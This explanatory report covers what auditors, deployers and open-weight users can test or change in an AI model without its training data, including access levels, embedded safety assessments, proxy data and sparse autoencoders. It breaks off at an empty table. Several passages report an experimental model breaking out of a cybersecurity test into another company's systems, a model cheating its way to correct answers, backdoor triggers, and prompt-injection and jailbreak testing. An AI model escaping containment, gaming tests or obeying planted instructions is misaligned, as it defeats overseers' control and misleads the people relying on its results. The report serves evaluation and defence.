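# What can be checked or changed in an AI model without its training data

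## What outsiders have, and what the missing data would tell them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its developer trains it on an enormous collection of writing, called the training data, by adjusting the network's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Developers rarely release this data, so most people who have to vouch for a model, build on it or run it can examine only the finished model.

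Outsiders fall into three groups. An auditor examines another organisation's model and reports on it to a regulator, a customer or the public. A downstream deployer builds the model into a service, such as a bank's support chat, and is responsible for the answers customers receive. An open-weight user runs an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anybody can download, usually without the training data. The groups overlap. For example, a hospital that downloads a model and offers it to its doctors is both a deployer and an open-weight user.

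### How developers make a model

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has billions of them, and they stay fixed once training ends. When the model processes text, each layer computes a vector of numbers for every token (a word or a piece of one). These vectors, called activations, change with the input, so studying them requires text as well as the weights.

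In pretraining, the network predicts each next token in a large part of the public internet and much else, and the training procedure adjusts its weights to make the right prediction more likely. Most of the model's knowledge comes from this stage. Fine-tuning then continues the training on far less material, for example to turn the text predictor into an assistant or teach it a company's house style. Some fine-tuning uses example conversations, and some uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts at a task, called rollouts, a grader scores them, and the training procedure makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. A released model's base model is the checkpoint from which the developer fine-tuned it.

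Fine-tuning can change every weight, which is expensive. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is the usual cheap alternative. It leaves a layer's weight matrix $W$ alone and learns a correction, so that the layer uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, $W$ holds about 16.8 million numbers. With $r = 16$, $A$ and $B$ together hold 131,072, under 1% as many. The price is that the correction can push the layer's output in at most 16 directions. For many changes of behaviour that is enough, and it puts retraining within reach of people with modest hardware.

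### Four levels of access

Outsiders with the least access can only send queries and read the replies. A company that pays to use a model through an interface has this same access to the model, but it also has logs of real conversations, the standing instructions it gave the model, and records of the tools the model called, which an auditor lacks. Queries show how a model behaves only on the inputs somebody thought to try.

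Someone with the weights can do much more. They can read activations, compute gradients (how an output would shift if a given weight changed), fine-tune the model, and test it without a hosted service's filters and rate limits.

Some developers also release the base model, so outsiders can subtract its weights from those of the fine-tuned model. The difference, $\Delta = \theta_{\text{released}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$, isolates what fine-tuning changed, which narrows the search. However, it consists of billions of unlabeled numbers, and it doesn't help with anything the base model learned in pretraining.

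Under supervised access inside the developer, an assessor works by the developer's rules, often on its premises and machines, and sees internal material that the developer has agreed to show. That material can include training data, which assessors don't see at the other levels of access. But the developer decides what the assessor may open and has a say in what gets published, whereas an open-weight user needs nobody's permission for either.

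The literature mostly sorts access into black-box, grey-box and white-box, but papers define these terms differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a proposal for investigating AI incidents, uses "grey-box" for a business that has its own logs and prompts but no access to the model's internals. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, use it for an evaluator who can see some internals, such as activations or the probabilities the model gives to each token. The forensics paper also includes the training data in "white-box" access, whereas Charnock and colleagues put information about training data on a separate scale from access to the model.

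It is better to keep the scales for access and information separate, because a person who downloads an open-weight model has full access to it but almost no information about how it was made. Charnock and colleagues propose three combined levels for outside evaluators, running from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information, and none of them describes this user.

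### What training data is for

If the hospital found that its model recommended ten times the right dose of some drug, the training data would help its staff in four ways.

The training data would show what the developer taught the model. Somebody could search it for the drug's name and perhaps find the faulty leaflet behind the error, or find nothing and suspect that the model made the figure up. This is laborious even for the developer. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* lists training data attribution among the methods open to a model's owner, though scale and tooling limit it. The paper also lists weight differencing, activation analysis and inspection for backdoors (behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger). Of these four methods, only attribution requires the training data. Differencing needs the base model, and the other two need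 the weights and some text.

The data would also identify what to remove and what to keep. Unlearning methods, which try to remove knowledge from a finished model, work from a forget set of examples that represent what should go. Here, those examples would be the leaflet and its copies. A retain set holds examples that represent what unlearning should leave intact, in this case the rest of pharmacology and everything else the model can do.

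The fourth use is less familiar. Many techniques for reading or editing a model rely on statistics of its activations, such as their average or the way they vary together. With $h_i$ as the activation for token $i$, a common quantity is

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i h_i^\top$$

which describes the patterns a layer normally carries, so that an edit can avoid disturbing them. The weights determine $h_i$ for any given text. They do not determine which texts to average over. Training data is the natural choice, being what the model grew up on.

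How well can other text substitute for the missing training data? In this report, "proxy data" means any such text, whether public corpora, the model's own output or synthetic text.

Proxy text can, in principle, replace the training data for nearly all work with activation statistics. An average over ordinary prose requires a fair sample of such prose, but it matters little whether the developer used those exact sentences. For a layer with activations of 4,096 numbers, inverting $C$ requires at least 4,096 tokens, a few pages of text, although a steady estimate takes many times more. Proxy text can miss rare inputs. If a backdoor responds to one odd phrase that the proxy text never contains, the statistics will look normal.

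Retain sets are harder because proxy text protects only the abilities it happens to exercise. If the hospital's sample contains no Portuguese, the model's Portuguese may deteriorate during unlearning without anyone noticing until a Portuguese-speaking patient does. Outsiders can reduce this risk by sampling widely and testing afterwards, but they have to guess which abilities to cover, while the developer could at least consult the training data.

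Whether an outsider can assemble a forget set depends on what the model must unlearn. If it is a subject, public or newly written texts about it will do. If it is a particular document, the outsider needs a copy. An author has a copy of their own book, but the hospital probably doesn't have one of the leaflet. Proxy data is not enough for the strictest standard of removal, retrain equivalence, which requires the unlearned model to behave like one trained from scratch on $D \setminus F$, the full data $D$ without the forget set $F$. Nobody can build that comparison model without $D$.

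Proxy data can't show what a developer trained a model on. A different text about the same drug is no evidence of whether the drug leaflet was in the collection. Outsiders can use the model's behaviour, or the training data summaries that some developers publish, to judge whether a claim about the collection is more or less likely, but only the holder of the data can check it directly.

### Access in late 2026

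Until this autumn, outside evaluators mostly tested models through external interfaces. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) reported that most third-party assessments relied on public information and public products, and that developers who granted deeper access usually did so through individual contracts whose terms were rarely public. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, a lab that tests models for covert misbehaviour, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

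Then, in the summer, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) concluded that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. On September 12 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same, with "employee-like access". Later that month, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommended that such assessments run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

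A smaller effort followed. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, named four organisations: Apollo Research; Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of models; METR, which evaluates frontier models; and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. The terms below come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and from OpenAI's text, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

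| Assessor | What it examines | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected released and unreleased models and checkpoints, "relevant" training data, evaluation results, records of training interventions, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour, researchers who can give context |
| Goodfire | Training runs, for monitoring, debugging and alignment | Model internals, analysed with Goodfire's own platform |
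| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Relevant checkpoints of that run, rollouts from training and evaluation, monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task) | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with their raw written reasoning; selected evaluations; many transcripts from past training and evaluation runs; safety documentation |

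Some of this access includes records of training. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own scored attempts, so METR's rollouts and Transluce's transcripts show much of what the model learned at that stage. Apollo's entry explicitly lists training data, but only "relevant" data.

The conditions on this access limit what the public will learn. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, and OpenAI must approve the staff involved. Transluce may ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce takes no payment and has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models. The unredacted version goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can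 establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report that. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

Critics compared this access with what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff outside the pre-approved list. Transluce wrote that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access.

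In early December the disagreement extended to Apollo's own pilot. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had announced a team of six for four months. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI now took the full scope to be "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and objected to pressure during the talks. Both statements appear in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026), a report in a small technology outlet. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* gives Apollo's side and adds that Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. The talks were still going on as of December 5.

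Chen's word "initial" allows for a narrow start that widens later. But OpenAI's November text also described the first stage, and it referred to multiple models and checkpoints, so if Meinke has the scope right, it has shrunk. The scope matters because one of the four claims Apollo is supposed to judge is that training did not incentivise subversion. A single bad incentive anywhere in training would refute that claim, and a clean result from one part of one model's training is very little evidence about the rest. Nightingale reached a similar conclusion in a memo that Faisal quotes, calling the access "insufficient to assess the claims".

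Even with wider access, an auditor would still have to trust the developer to be honest about what it had handed over. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits, and an auditor can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. They judge that the top two levels are not yet feasible.

None of these agreements covers the models that open-weight users download, which are heavily used. Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, cites a Mozilla report that found seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight in August 2026, measured by volume of text. The figure covers only one marketplace and excludes people who run downloaded copies privately. The models' developers don't usually release the training data, and users can remove the safeguards. Anyone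 can test the models without permission. Hanna Foerster, a Cambridge doctoral student, told Hall that this is part of their appeal to academics who study offensive cyber capabilities and struggle to get special access to closed models. This openness also means that a hospital with a downloaded model may have to do the testing itself.

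## Building substitute data

Outsiders can get proxy data from public text, the model itself, another model asked to write it, or public text selected using the original model's weights.

Public web text is the usual substitute. It is free and plentiful, and it overlaps with most pretraining data because developers scrape the same internet. Text collected for another developer's model can also be used. The Qwen3 experiments in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) used a sample of the pretraining corpus for SmolLM2, an unrelated small model. Web text represents ordinary prose and common knowledge well, but it contains few conversations between a person and an assistant, and nothing that a company wrote privately for fine-tuning. It would give the hospital many pages about drugs but hardly any examples of a doctor asking a chatbot for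 a dose.

A model can also supply its own text. The user gives it a start marker or a few words, samples a continuation, and repeats this until there is enough text. The text reflects patterns the model learned, including those from private data. It will lack anything the model writes very rarely or only in response to a particular prompt. The sampling method also affects the text. *Recover-LoRA* (2025), a method for repairing a model with damaged weights, uses a pretrained model to generate the first three to five tokens deterministically, for stability, and the rest by random sampling, for variety. People who retrain a model also mix in its own text to preserve old abilities.

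Text generated by another model is the easiest to target at a particular subject. The hospital could ask a model for a thousand questions about dosage in Portuguese, and people who want to make a model unlearn a subject can generate a forget set in the same way. However, this text covers only the gaps that somebody has thought of, and it has the style and mistakes of the model that wrote it.

### Choosing public text with the weights

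Somebody with both the base model and the fine-tuned model can do better than a general sample. The weight difference shows which way fine-tuning moved the model, so it is possible to look for public documents that would have moved it the same way. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, turned this idea into a method called SELECT. It has three steps:

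1. The fine-tuned model labels a pool of public text. If the model sorts news by topic, every Wikipedia passage in the pool gets whichever topic the model assigns to it.
2. For each labelled passage, the outsider computes the gradient at the base model, which shows how one training step on that passage would shift the weights. To save memory, SELECT uses only the last layer's gradient and compresses it to 4,096 numbers by a random projection that roughly preserves dot products.
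3. The outsider builds up a set $B$ one passage at a time, always adding the passage that brings the set's total gradient closest to the direction of the weight difference $\Delta$.

In symbols, the aim is

$$\max_{B}\ \cos\Big(-\sum_{x \in B} \nabla \ell(x;\theta_{\text{base}}),\ \Delta\Big)$$

where $\ell$ is the training loss. The minus sign is there because training moves weights against the gradient. The formula that Morris and colleagues print omits the sign and adds up plain dot products. The passages with the highest individual scores would maximise a sum like that, so building the set step by step makes a difference only if the direction of the total counts, as it does with the cosine.

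The passages with the best individual scores tend to resemble each other, and a model learns very little from many near-copies. On a news-sorting task, training on the passages with the best individual scores gave 48% accuracy, compared with 66% for passages picked at random.

A gradient at the base model describes only the first step of training. SELECT therefore also computes gradients at points on the straight line between the two sets of weights. These points stand in for the checkpoints the developer didn't release.

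To test the method, Morris and colleagues fine-tuned models on 10,000 examples per task. They then used SELECT to pick 1,000 passages from a pool of 10,000, trained the base model on those, and measured how well it did the original task. The random passages in the table also had labels from the fine-tuned model. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better. The last column shows how much SELECT closed the gap between the random result and the result with the true data.

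| Task | Random passages | SELECT | True data | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 4 topics (accuracy) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% | 64% |
| DBPedia, 14 categories (accuracy) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% | 41% |
| IMDB, 2 classes of film review (accuracy) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% | 33% |
| Web text, Llama 3.2 3B (perplexity) | 3.31 | 2.30 | 2.01 | 78% |

These results are good for someone who has seen none of the data. However, on the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, taking the passages with the lowest perplexity worked about as well as SELECT (2.63 against 2.61). The tests also used a validation set, which a real outsider wouldn't have, to choose the best of 100 rounds of training.

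The selected passages also weren't much like the true data. Morris and colleagues measured the distance between the two collections by comparing the meanings of their sentences. For AG News, the distance fell from 1.11 with random passages to 1.07 with SELECT, whereas a thousand of the true examples would have scored 0.685. SELECT found text that has roughly the same effect in training, but it would be a mistake to present that text as evidence of what the developer used. SELECT can pick out true documents if they are in the pool. When the team mixed leaked training examples into the pool, the selection moved closer to the true data as the leaked share grew.

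The results depend heavily on that pool, because no selection method can find medical conversations in a pool of film reviews. For the AG News task, a pool of Wikipedia passages gave 79% accuracy, while a pool of film reviews gave 36%.

The same method almost certainly couldn't reconstruct a pretraining corpus. Fine-tuning sets often come to less than 1 GB of text, and a model has room to memorise that much. A pretraining corpus of ten trillion tokens takes up about 40 TB, while the weights of a model with eight billion parameters take up 16 GB, so they can't hold most of the corpus. Pretraining also has no base model to subtract, only the random weights from which the developer started. Finally, SELECT assumes that gradients near the start of training point towards the final weights, which is reasonable for three passes over 10,000 examples but much less so for a training run that lasts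 months.

A less ambitious goal is to estimate how much of a fine-tuning set came from each domain, such as medicine or law. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) takes sample texts from each candidate domain and measures how strongly their gradients point towards the fine-tuned weights, at 15 points between the original and fine-tuned weights. A small network then turns these scores into percentages. On GPT-2, the estimates were off by an average of 10 percentage points per domain, compared with 15 for guessing equal shares. On BERT, an older and smaller model, they were off by about 5.

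WARP's "domains" were the classes of a single labelled dataset, and its sample texts came from the same source as the training data. The team also had to train the small network on 32 other models, which they had fine-tuned on known mixtures. Without that network, the error on BERT rose to 9 points, compared with 6 points for a simple count of which samples the fine-tuned model predicted better than the base model did. If an outsider leaves a domain off the list, the percentages will still add up to 100, so the total won't reveal the omission.

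### Sparse autoencoders as a test of proxy data

The activation averages in the previous section settle down after a fairly modest sample. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is much more demanding, which makes it a good way to find out how much the choice of proxy matters. An SAE is a second network that splits each activation into a few active features out of many thousands, in the hope that people can interpret them: one for legal citations, say, and another for dosages. It computes

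$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $h$ is the activation, $\sigma$ leaves nearly all the entries of $z$ at zero, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible. An SAE learns its features entirely from the activations it gets, so a poor proxy should produce a poor set of features.

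A developer can avoid the problem because it has the training data. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI's researchers trained an SAE on GPT-4o's base model with 136 billion tokens of text from the pretraining distribution, then applied it to chats with fine-tuned versions of the model.

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, trained SAEs without any outside text. They gave each model only the token that marks the start of a text, had it generate about 100 million tokens, and trained SAEs on the result. For comparison, they trained other SAEs on two web corpora, the Pile and FineWeb. They counted a feature as "fake" if it fired on more than 10% of random token sequences, since a feature that responds to gibberish probably doesn't stand for anything.

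Self-generated text gave fewer fake features in five of the seven models, but the differences were small. For Llama 3.1 8B, about 68 of 16,384 features (0.42%) were fake with self-generated text and about 88 (0.53%) with the Pile. The two exceptions were Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, so one of their "proxies" was the real training data. Even for these models, FineWeb produced slightly fewer fake features than the Pile did. By this measure at least, having the actual training data was no advantage over having a similar corpus.

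Self-generated text did worse on stability. Cho and colleagues trained each SAE twice from different random starting points, or seeds, and counted how many features turned up both times. In all five models they compared this way, a larger share of features recurred with the better of the two web corpora than with the model's own text. For Llama 3.2 3B, the shares were 22% and 18%. A likely reason is that the generated samples all began in similar ways. The first tokens of Gemma 2B's texts covered only 0.4% of its vocabulary. Many tokens would be odd openings anyway, but a narrow set of openings probably leads to a narrow set of subjects. Cho and colleagues suggest forcing a wider range of first tokens or sampling more randomly. They didn't test chat models, which most deployers use.

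To test how much text an SAE needs, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens of web text and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They counted a feature as reproduced if its directions for detecting the feature and for writing it back both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of a single feature in the reference SAE. BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features, and ReLU, which penalises the total amount of activity, are two ways to keep most features at zero.

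| Model and SAE type | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |

Features that fail to match can be badly wrong. In one pair from Gemma, a feature for medical words, particularly about cancer, was closest to a reference feature for mathematical expressions and code.

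The 500-million-token SAE is itself an imperfect reference, because the features an SAE learns depend partly on its random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed and found that two SAEs shared just 30% of their features on Llama 3 8B and 42% on Pythia 160M, even though the Pythia SAEs were trained on eight billion tokens of the model's real training data. So 29% after 50 million tokens looks less alarming. But the comparison may make the small samples look better than they are, because two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print have the same index number in both SAEs, which suggests that the runs shared a seed.

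Ghosh and colleagues also give four conditions under which a smaller random sample would lead to the same features in the long run. Both runs must use the same objective, the sample must represent the full dataset, training must find the best solution, and only one set of features can be best. Results with different seeds suggest that in practice either training doesn't find the best solution or more than one set of features is best. More proxy data can make the sample more representative, but it won't fix either of these problems.

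### Why good reconstruction is not enough

The SAEs trained on small samples scored well on the usual measure. On Qwen3-8B, a BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens preserved 98.4% to 98.7% of the model's predictive performance when its reconstructions replaced the real activations. With 500 million tokens, the figure was 98.9% to 99.1%. Yet barely 1% of the features matched at 5 million tokens, so these scores alone can't show whether the training sample was large enough.

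Many sets of features can rebuild the same activations. Similarly, a traveller on a flat map can reach any point using any two directions that aren't parallel, so the destination doesn't show which two the traveller used. Keeping most features at zero rules out many alternatives, but evidently not all. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) built artificial data whose true features they knew and tried four SAE designs on it. Three of the designs explained about 71% of the variance but found only 7% to 9% of the true features. On real models, SAEs with feature directions or firing patterns fixed at random scored almost as high on interpretability as properly trained ones (0.87 against 0.90).

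Reconstruction scores can also mislead through simple arithmetic. In many models a few activation values are enormous, and nearly all the variance lies along one direction. If that direction holds a share $w$ of the variance and the SAE reproduces it almost perfectly, then

$$\text{unexplained share overall} \approx (1 - w) \times \text{unexplained share of everything else}$$

For Qwen-2.5-7B, $w$ is about 99.9%. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that their SAEs for this model explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction. Different runs rebuilt that direction from different features, so the features that seemed most important were also the least reliable. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 features had no counterpart in a second run.

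Delisle and Tan's remedy requires no extra data. They remove the main direction before training and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of matching features among the top 50 to between 73% and 99.5%. Across all features, the share stayed between 44% and 68%.

An outsider can therefore learn roughly what a layer represents from a few million tokens. They need far more text to tell a regulator that a particular feature represents deception, and should train the SAE several times to check that the feature reappears.

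### Checking whether a proxy fits

Without the training data, nobody can directly measure how well a proxy matches it. Outsiders can only check whether their results depend on their choice of proxy, most simply by repeating the work with a different kind of corpus and seeing what changes.

Testing on subjects the proxy didn't cover also helps. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* looked for features in Gemma 2 that track whether a question is answerable. Features that worked on one dataset worked inconsistently on others.

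An outsider's sampling method can also introduce bias. Ghosh and colleagues found that picking the most varied activations favours unusually large ones. With 5 million tokens from Gemma, the average activation size rose by 29% and reconstruction got worse, although automatically written descriptions of the features tended to improve. A random sample is safer for anything that relies on averages.

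Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, offer a way to find gaps and fill them. They run a large reference collection, which they call the anchor, through an SAE and list the features relevant to the task that fire on it. Then they compute the coverage of a smaller dataset:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{relevant features that fire on the dataset}}{\text{relevant features that fire on the anchor}}$$

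For each missing feature, another model writes candidate texts from a description of it. The team uses the SAE's scores to pick one text that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly. The writing model then produces more texts using both as examples, and the team keeps only those that activate the feature strongly enough. A model trained on 2,000 of these texts did about as well on a test of following instructions as one trained on 300,000 texts from an earlier method.

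That was a test of training data, but an outsider could use the same ratio to compare proxies. A high score would offer some reassurance, but a proxy could score 100% and still contain no Portuguese. If the anchor has no Portuguese, the ratio doesn't count Portuguese features, and an SAE trained on English text may not have any to count.

The most informative check is whether the proxy reveals a behaviour the model is known to have. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* did this for refusal. Earlier research had found that chat models have a "refusal direction", the average difference between their activations on harmful and on harmless requests. The team trained two SAEs on a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, using 400 million tokens for each. One was trained on the Pile, wrapped in the model's chat format, and the other on real conversations with chatbots.

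The SAE trained on conversations explained 81% of the variance on chat text, not far above the 75% explained by the SAE trained on the Pile. But a single feature from the conversation SAE captured the refusal direction better than 32 features from the Pile SAE. The Pile has plenty of text about bombs but few requests for help building one, so the nearest feature in its SAE represented harm in general.

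The choice of text mattered more than the choice of model. An SAE trained on conversations with the base model's activations captured refusal better than one trained on the Pile with the chat model's own activations. This result comes from one small model with a single SAE per dataset, so the size of the effect may differ in other models. Another SAE, trained on only 100 million tokens, all of them user requests, also beat the one trained on the Pile.

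### Behaviour the proxy never shows

That remedy works only for behaviour that somebody already knows to look for. It can't reveal a backdoor whose trigger phrase is missing from the proxy data. A better statistic can't either, because the model's activations on that data may be identical to those of a model without the backdoor.

A larger sample helps only if it contains the behaviour. If the phrase occurs once in a billion tokens of ordinary text, a random sample of 500 million tokens has about a 39% chance of including it at least once. One occurrence would barely change an average, and an SAE with 16,000 features would almost certainly not learn a feature for it. Self-generated text has the same weakness, unless the model sometimes writes the phrase unprompted.

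The backdoor is still in the weights, so someone who has them can search for inputs that trigger it or compare the model with its base model.

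## Testing behaviour with small test sets

Testing a model's behaviour depends less on the training data than any other work an outsider can do on it. The tester asks the model questions and judges the answers, which doesn't even require the weights. If the hospital's staff want to know how often their model recommends a dangerous dose, they can ask it 300 dosage questions. The developer would have to run much the same test. It could use the training data to choose which drugs to ask about and to check whether the model had been trained on the test questions, but not to find the failure rate.

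A single test result can prove that a model can fail in a certain way or do a certain task, such as recommending a dangerous dose or writing a working exploit. No number of tests proves that a model never fails or can't do something. A tester can only put an upper limit on how often the model fails on similar inputs, or report that it didn't manage a task under the conditions tried.

### How to run a test

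A test starts with a claim that the results could refute, such as "Fewer than 1% of the model's answers to our doctors' dosage questions contain a dangerous dose." This claim names the inputs, the failure and the rate, whereas "The model is safe for our doctors" is too vague. The staff should write down the claim and what counts as dangerous before they see any answers.

A claim about a model's behaviour should be tested on a random sample of the inputs it covers. A hospital, for example, can take the sample from its logs. An auditor without logs has to write questions or use a public test, which the developer may have trained the model on.

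How hard a tester should try to get good answers from a model depends on the claim being tested. To predict what its doctors will see, a hospital should run the model exactly as they do, with the same instructions and settings. To find out what a criminal could get from the model, a tester should look for the best prompt, supply tools and allow many attempts. Getting the best performance out of a model is called elicitation.

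Scoring should cover how a model reached its answers as well as whether they are right. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the firm Irregular in which the model violated its instructions. A scorer that checked only the answers would have counted the cheating as skill. The tester should also check some verdicts by hand to measure the scorer's error rate.

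The last step is to report the uncertainty, which for small tests can be large.

### What a clean run shows

Suppose the hospital asks 300 questions and finds no dangerous doses. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run is $(1-p)^{300}$. For $p = 1\%$, that is 4.9%. A model with a failure rate of 1% or more would therefore pass less than one time in twenty, which makes 1% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For $n$ trials, solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives

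$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly $-3$. With 3,000 clean trials the bound falls to 0.1%. A single failure in 300 raises it to about 1.6%, and two failures raise it to 2.1%.

A failure rate within these bounds can still produce many dangerous answers. If the hospital's doctors ask 10,000 questions a day, a rate just under 1% means almost 100 dangerous answers a day.

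The formula also assumes independent trials. If the 300 questions are really 30 questions in ten wordings each, the model will tend to get all ten wordings right or all ten wrong. A standard correction for $m$ versions of each question, whose results have correlation $\rho$, is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, the 300 trials give about as much information as 55 independent trials, and the bound rises to about 5%. Scoring errors also weaken the result. If the scorer catches only 80% of dangerous doses, a bound of 1% becomes 1.25%.

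NIST, the US standards agency, argues in AI 800-3 that evaluations are more valid statistically when evaluators explicitly adopt a statistical model for analysing the results. For the hospital, this would mean stating that it treats the questions as independent draws from one pool, so that others can object if they aren't.

### Comparing a model before and after a change

People who edit, retrain or compress a model need to know whether they damaged it. The efficient way is to ask both versions the same questions and look only at the answers that changed. Suppose that out of 1,000 questions, the new version gets 40 wrong that the old one got right, and 22 right that the old one got wrong. If the change made no difference overall, each of these 62 questions was equally likely to go either way. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

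$$z = \frac{40 - 22}{\sqrt{40 + 22}} \approx 2.3$$

Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 2% of the time, so the change probably did some harm. The best estimate is a loss of 1.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 3.3 points.

Asking each version a different set of 1,000 questions would have been much less sensitive than the paired test, because one set could be harder than the other by chance. With separate sets, a fall in accuracy from 80% to 78.2% would give a z-score of only about 1.

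A low z-score doesn't show that a change was harmless. With 30 questions newly wrong and 30 newly right, $z$ is zero, but the interval still includes a loss of about 1.5 points. Testing many subjects separately can produce false positives. If nothing has changed in any of 20 subjects, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% threshold for a real difference.

### Inputs the sample missed

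Both calculations apply only to the kind of input in the sample. If a share $q$ of real questions are of a kind that the test left out, the overall failure rate is

$$p = (1-q)\,p_{\text{tested}} + q\,p_{\text{untested}}$$

and the test provides no information about $p_{\text{untested}}$. If 2% of the hospital's questions are in Portuguese and the test was entirely in English, 300 clean answers are compatible with an overall failure rate of nearly 3%. For the Portuguese-speaking patients, the rate could be 100%. The paired test has the same gap.

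For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, gave a Chinese open-weight model 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. The model refused most of them, even when the evaluators added a public jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round refusals. But it refused none of the 10 tasks in which it had to build an exploit step by step with tools. The results of the first test would have been a very poor guide to the model's behaviour in the second.

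A failure rate measured on a fixed list of attacks can understate the risk from attackers who keep searching for inputs that work. CAISI inserted malicious instructions into the emails, calendar events and documents that GLM-5.2 handled as an agent. None of 31 publicly available attacks succeeded. CAISI then used an automated system that repeatedly tries attacks and adapts them to the model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more of these attempts than other open-weight models did, but fewer than the closed US models.

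### A government test of an open-weight model

CAISI's assessment is also an example of a full evaluation done without the developer's data. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and CAISI published its results a month later. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It chose a version with lower-precision weights because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own users, and it followed Z.ai's recommended settings. CAISI first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly.

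The table shows CAISI's results on six benchmarks, in percent with standard errors. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 are Anthropic models, GPT-5.5 is OpenAI's, and DeepSeek V4 Pro is another Chinese open-weight model.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
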